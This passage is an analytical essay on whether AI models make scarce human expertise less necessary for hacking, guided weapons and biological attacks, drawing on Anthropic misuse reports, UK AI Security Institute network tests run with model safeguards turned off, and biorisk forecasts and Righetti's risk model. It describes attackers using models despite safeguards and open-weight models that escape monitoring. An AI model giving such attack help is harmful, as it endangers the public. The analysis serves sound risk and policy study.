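Anthropic's September 2026 report describes individuals whose hacking would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, including a political activist, several criminals and someone working for a state's spies. A suspected member of one extortion group used AI agents to do nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 organisations. Anthropic says investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication whether a state or one person is behind it.

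The comparison with a year earlier is Anthropic's own judgment, since nobody ran the same campaigns without a model. It also chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. But none of these hackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the cases may understate what a person could now do with the best models and no safeguards.

An earlier case gives a rough idea of how much labour a model can save. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used a model to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

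If the remaining work took people as long as before, one or two people could do a job that once needed ten. If each member had a 10% chance of giving the project away, the figure invented earlier for illustration, the chance that it stayed secret would rise from 35% with ten people to 81% with two or 90% with one.

But the people in that campaign chose the targets and built the system that directed the model, which probably took more skill than the tasks they gave it. The model also sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret. So the case is good evidence that a model can replace a lot of skilled labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace a team's most expert member. The 2026 cases go further, because some of the people in charge had no organisation behind them.

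### Skill and risk among banned users

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked at a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm.

Guru and colleagues took technical skill out of the risk score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and what was left, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. If dangerous hacking still depended on expertise, the more skilled users should have scored much higher. The share of accounts with at least medium risk also rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and more low-skilled and moderately skilled users were asking for help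 during live attacks.

This fits the claim that skill no longer separates dangerous hackers from the rest, but there are good reasons for caution:

- The score partly measures how much the model helped. An expert who needs little help may score low and still be very dangerous.
- Guru and colleagues judged skill from what people did on Anthropic's services. Errors in that judgment would make the correlation look weaker than it is.
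- The study has no comparison group from before AI, so it can't show that skill used to matter more.
- The accounts were a selected subset, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

The score also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Most of these people used the model to prepare attacks, and only 54 of the 832 used it to spread through a network they had already entered. Those 54 scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. So as of March 2026, most of the hackers Anthropic studied were still doing much of the later work themselves or with other tools.

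### The British test network

By the end of the year, models could do that later work without a person. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls. In some earlier tests, the institute left a weak point for the model to find, but this time it deliberately left none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the typical times and costs.

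| OpenAI model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78% (the one-sided 95% bound, 0.05^(1/12)). In April, the AI Security Institute reported that the best model at the time had finished an easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts. At $168, the new model also probably costs less than a specialist would charge for a day's work.

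The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security staff were watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though they had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The test therefore shows that the models can do long and difficult expert work, but not that they could do it unnoticed against an organisation that is defending itself.

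Nobody timed human experts on the same network, so we can't tell from this result how many people a model replaces, or how skilled they would have to be. Some press coverage compared the model's fastest run, just over five hours, with the five months it took to build the network, but building the test is a different job from passing it.

Even so, it removes one obstacle that was important in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices can't tell good advice from bad, but here no novice had to judge any advice. The models started from a general goal, tried different approaches, and tried again when one failed. This is easy on a computer because a failure is usually obvious quickly and trying again takes little effort.

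The best human hackers may still be hard to replace. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the elite ones. Those challenges involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. A government that wants this ability may still need to recruit people like the three Americans in the Emirati case, so limits on whom such people may work for could remain useful for longer than the results on the test network suggest.

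### Attacks that the companies don't see

Anthropic can report only on the Claude users it catches. It doesn't see what they do on other models and often doesn't learn how their projects end. It also sells the models and the security services it recommends, so evidence from governments is a useful check.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but attacks had not yet risen comparably. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

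The centre's account is less dramatic than Anthropic's. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also easy to detect. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the centre saw. Attacks of this sort never depended on scarce experts, so limits on former intelligence staff had not been holding them back.

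The centre also found that many attackers were using cheap open-weight models, which the companies can't monitor at all, or illegal resellers. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap holds, anyone may be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities by mid-2027.

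### The weapons group in Yemen

Anthropic's report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop conventional weapons. The group was working on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and another set of missiles. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code, reviewing it or doing research.

An American engineer who did this work for the group without a licence would almost certainly have broken the export rules that prosecutors used in the Emirati case. The group got much of the same help from an American model, although Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests. The group didn't have to find an engineer willing to take that risk, and there was no engineer who could report it. This is one of the clearest cases of a model replacing the people that controls on expertise are meant to keep out of a weapons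 programme.

The group test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The failure is weak evidence about the quality of the software, because experienced rocket engineers' tests also fail, and the fault may have been in the hardware. Anthropic could see only part of the wider programme. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

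In the other development cases, a small Russian freelance team wrote software for a drone swarm and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. A military researcher in China developed 12 versions of a suite of about 16 software modules. A third user, probably linked to a Chinese arms manufacturer, produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. In all these cases, the people already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware. The model replaced programmers, analysts or writers, but someone still had to know what to build, obtain the parts and test the result.

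### Whether biology and nuclear work will follow

One answer is that these results don't carry over very far, because so much biological and nuclear work happens away from a computer. Suppose a fraction *s* of the human work in a project is on a computer, and a model cuts that part to 1/*k* of what it was. The human work left, as a share of the original, is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*.

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine.

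| Project | Share of work on a computer (invented) | Human work left if a model cuts that part to a tenth | Human work left with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a network | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Guided weapon | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Biological or nuclear weapon | 10% | 91% | 90% |

On these figures, even a perfect model would leave people to do nine-tenths of the human work in a biological or nuclear programme. Physical work also slows trial and error. The Yemeni group, for example, needed another rocket for its next test. The novices in the Active Site trial had advice from several models and still mostly failed at the lab work.

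The opposing argument is that a small share of the work can decide whether the rest succeeds. In that trial's DNA task, a wrong choice at a computer made many attempts certain to fail before the bench work began. Similarly, a state can have staff and equipment but be held back by one unsolved problem, which is why officials worried about "targeted recruitment" of single specialists.

The weapons cases support this answer for people who already have most of what they need. A trained biologist with a laboratory resembles the Yemeni group more than a novice does, and the people in the report's biology cases were working scientists. A model could fill the gaps in such a person's knowledge, as it seems to have done for the generalists in Anthropic's plant disease exercises. The cases give much less reason to think someone could start without skills or equipment.

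We lack direct evidence about nuclear weapons, because nuclear work is not among the seven kinds of misuse covered in Anthropic's report. The missile work is probably the closest case, since a state that has built a warhead usually wants a missile to carry it. Models may therefore make nuclear weapons easier to deliver before they make them easier to build. In that case, licensing of missile engineers' technical help would become less effective before controls on warhead designers did.

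## What experts and forecasters expect

Companies can count the hackers they ban, but biological attacks are so rare that past cases give little idea of how much danger AI adds. Any figure has to rely on people's judgment. In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for probabilities in a structured survey and combine the answers. The estimates are rough, but unlike written tests and laboratory trials, they address how much more harm to expect if more people become able to cause it.

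### How researchers collect the probabilities

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one common procedure. Each specialist gets the same background material and makes a first estimate alone, with written reasons. The specialists then discuss their disagreements, and each makes a second estimate. They don't have to reach a consensus or change their minds. Finally, the researchers combine the second estimates.

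Surveys on biological risk mostly report the median, which can be far from the mean when people disagree widely. If five specialists put a yearly risk at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is about 1.3%. Using the median keeps one eccentric answer from distorting the result much, but it also hides the views of a minority who think the danger is severe.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on the subject thought meaningful estimates need people who know both the dangerous field and AI, and that such people are very scarce. Many experts who are invited to take part in surveys also don't reply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% finished the survey, and they may have been more worried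 than the rest.

The larger problem is that the estimates are hard to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that specialists in hacking can compare their estimates with decades of incident records, while specialists in biology have to reason about attacks that haven't happened. New evidence also accumulates very slowly. If the true yearly risk of a deadly epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of a decade without one is 97%, and if the risk is five times higher, at 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore give us almost no evidence about which figure was right.

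In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts on biological risk gave a median probability of 1% that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median among superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in forecasting contests, was 0.01%. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

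AI may ease the shortage of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced a dashboard on which four leading models forecast catastrophes, including human-caused epidemics. By July 2026, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. But accuracy on ordinary questions may not extend to very rare events. The models' median forecast was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. A panel of human experts had said 2% on a similar question, and nobody can yet tell which is closer.

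### The 2025 survey

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They gave one forecast for the world as they expected it to be, and others for 13 hypothetical advances in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the specialists:

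| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two kinds of safeguard in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed, though. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) used some of the survey's data and found that respondents' estimates of how many people could make a virus spanned several orders of magnitude.

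The second and third rows of the table are hard to reconcile. The specialists' median was slightly lower for a world in which half of all non-experts can make a live influenza virus than for one in which a model does well on a written test, even though the influenza scenario sounds far more dangerous. The difference may be noise in a small sample, but it suggests that respondents could recognize a scenario as noticeably worse than the present more reliably than they could distinguish one bad scenario from another.

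The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents didn't expect a model to match the best of five teams of virologists on it until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached that level by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the 13 advances, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

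These forecasts imply a rise in risk to 1.5% that month only if respondents still thought the test meant as much after a model had passed it. Someone who expected the result in the 2030s may have imagined a much more capable model than o3, and might decide after seeing it that the test was easier than it looked. The institute's next survey suggests that something like this happened. It began after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, and its respondents gave a median risk of 0.3%, which shows no fivefold increase. However, they were a different sample, and their question also counted epidemics that caused $1 trillion in damage.

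The first safeguard in the last row was a requirement to keep the most advanced models closed and protect them against users who try to get round their restrictions. The second was a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The specialists judged that together these would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 89%. The medians don't show how much each would achieve alone. This matters because capable open-weight models are already available, so only the DNA screening could still work as the specialists imagined it.

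### Predicting the laboratory trial

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that are answered early, and the Active Site trial of novices provided some of these. Before the trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
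|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The people who knew the work best made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With so few virologists, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

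The superforecasters predicted the success rates much more accurately than the virologists did, but the virologists came closer on how much models would raise them. The superforecasters' medians imply that models would double the rate and the virologists' imply an increase of a third, while the trial found no increase. For controls that rely on expertise being scarce, the relative increase matters at least as much as the success rate.

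Models mastered a written test years sooner than respondents in the first institute survey expected, but they helped less in the laboratory than respondents in the second expected. People who forecast the effect of AI on dangerous skills may underestimate what models know and overestimate what beginners can do with that knowledge.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the result. By Parry and colleagues' count, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although they write in their summary that most forecasters lowered it slightly. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

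In the original survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts were considerably closer together in the second round. By then respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some may have moved towards the group without learning much about the risk.

### What a stronger result would mean

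Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that the trial was repeated with newer models and found a large effect. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk of an epidemic was 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A fivefold difference in success rates therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. If half the novices succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3%.

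These answers lie close to a straight line. Let *u* be the success rate with models, divided by 5%. Then

yearly risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.1% × *u*

gives 0.3% when *u* is 1, 0.7% when it is 5, and 1.2% when it is 10. Read this way, the respondents thought that about a third of the present risk depends on what novices can do, and that the other two-thirds comes from elsewhere. They did not break their forecasts down themselves, but trained people, states and laboratory accidents are the obvious candidates. (The survey's definition of "human-caused" includes accidents, which no amount of screening for bad intentions would prevent.)

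Respondents didn't expect a fivefold uplift soon. In the second round, their median forecast for novices with models was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They may be wrong again, since they answered before SecureBio and RAND published their reanalysis of the trial.

### Righetti's model

Asking for a single probability leaves the reasoning hidden. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Oxford-founded policy group GovAI, instead divided the problem into steps and estimated each one separately. His subject is narrower than the institute's: an individual or very small group that deliberately causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. For each type of person, he estimates

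- *A*, the number of people with the means to try;
- *L*, the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory;
- *O*, the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as screening by DNA companies and detection by the police;
- *R*, the share who would try in a given year.

Multiplying these gives the expected number of capable people who try each year. He then multiplies the total by *E*, the 20% chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic:

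yearly risk ≈ *E* × Σ (*A* × *L* × *O* × *R*).

In his main AI scenario, models raise the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points and help them produce a satisfactory plan for an attack. The table gives the values before and after for each input the scenario changes.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
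| *A* | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L* | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| *O* | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

With these central values, the expected number of capable people who try is about 0.008 a year before AI and 0.057 after. A fifth of those attempts become epidemics, so the annual risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti also ran simulations that allow for the uncertainty in each input and found nearly the same rise, from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The number of capable people increases about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk increases only sevenfold because he thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try than PhDs.

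Righetti leaves *O* unchanged despite AI's help with planning. He reasons that science graduates who can make a virus without AI must be unusually able, so they would also be good at the practical side. Those who need AI for the laboratory work would be less able, and he assumes that the help with planning roughly makes up for this.

### From probabilities to deaths

Righetti puts the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing by the added risk gives the number of deaths per epidemic that this implies:

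12,000 / (1.0% − 0.15%) ≈ 1.4 million.

His own input for deaths per epidemic is higher, at an average of about 2.5 million. The two differ because his headline figures are medians from the simulations, and a few enormous epidemics pull the average well above the median. With the 2.5 million average, the same rise in risk would mean about 21,000 extra deaths a year. "Expected deaths" normally means an average, so the headline figure is probably lower than his assumptions imply.

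The weakest input is *R*, the share of people who would try. Righetti based it partly on known cases, of which he counts roughly two in 30 years that are comparable, and partly on much more common crimes, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. He allows that the true rate could be about ten times higher or lower. Changing it for science graduates alone, and leaving the rest of the AI scenario as it was, has a large effect:

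| Science graduates who would try, per million a year | Yearly risk | Deaths a year, at 1.4 million per epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.5% | 7,000 |
| 0.06 (Righetti's value) | 1.1% | 16,000 |
| 0.6 | 7.3% | 102,000 |

Righetti also assumes that more people would be tempted if their odds of success were better, so he doubles *R* for everyone except the PhDs. Without that doubling, the risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.7%. Nearly half of the increase he attributes to AI comes from this guess about motives, which no laboratory trial can test.

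Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. This is only modest support for the model, because the reviewers had read his draft first and may have stayed close to his numbers. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. The institute's survey isn't independent confirmation either, because Righetti used its answers to help set his inputs.

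Judging by the Active Site trial, the AI scenario had not occurred by mid-2025. Righetti's threshold for it is a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of science graduates who can make a complete influenza virus within three months.

### What the estimates imply for controls on people

None of these studies examined how clearances, records checks or licences would change the risk. The closest safeguard they covered was requiring DNA companies to screen their customers, which is a check on people, but on buyers rather than experts.

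Righetti's model separates a small group of trained PhDs from everybody else. His inputs imply that the PhDs account for about 74% of the risk in his model before AI, though they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people it covers. Their share falls to about 21% in the AI scenario. If governments could vet all the PhDs perfectly, this would remove about three-quarters of the risk before AI and about a fifth in the AI scenario.

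In absolute terms, though, vetting the PhDs would become more valuable. It would prevent 0.12 percentage points of yearly risk before AI and 0.24 after, because Righetti assumes that models also double the share of PhDs who could make a virus. So these figures support keeping checks on trained people but relying less on those checks.

No government vets close to all of the people in Righetti's PhD group. If all 8,902 people approved by the Federal Select Agent Program were typical members of that group, they would make up 6% of it and account for about 4% of the total risk before AI and 1% after. Their real share of the risk could be higher, because people who work with dangerous pathogens are probably more capable than the average biologist. Even so, nobody has tried to get most of the protection that vetting PhDs could offer in this model.

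All of this depends on how likely trained people are to attempt an attack. Righetti assumes that PhDs are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates were before AI, because they know more about what is possible and are more likely to succeed. Amodei thinks ability and motive may be negatively correlated, which would make trained people less likely to try. If PhDs were only as likely to try as other science graduates were before AI, they would account for about 22% of the risk before AI and 3% after. Under either assumption, AI greatly reduces the share of the threat that vetting PhDs could cover, but if Amodei is right, that share was small to begin with.

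The model also leaves out large groups and states, which are the most likely to recruit an expert. A lone attacker who works from public sources doesn't recruit anyone, so these estimates can't show how much weaker a control becomes when an AI assistant makes recruitment unnecessary.
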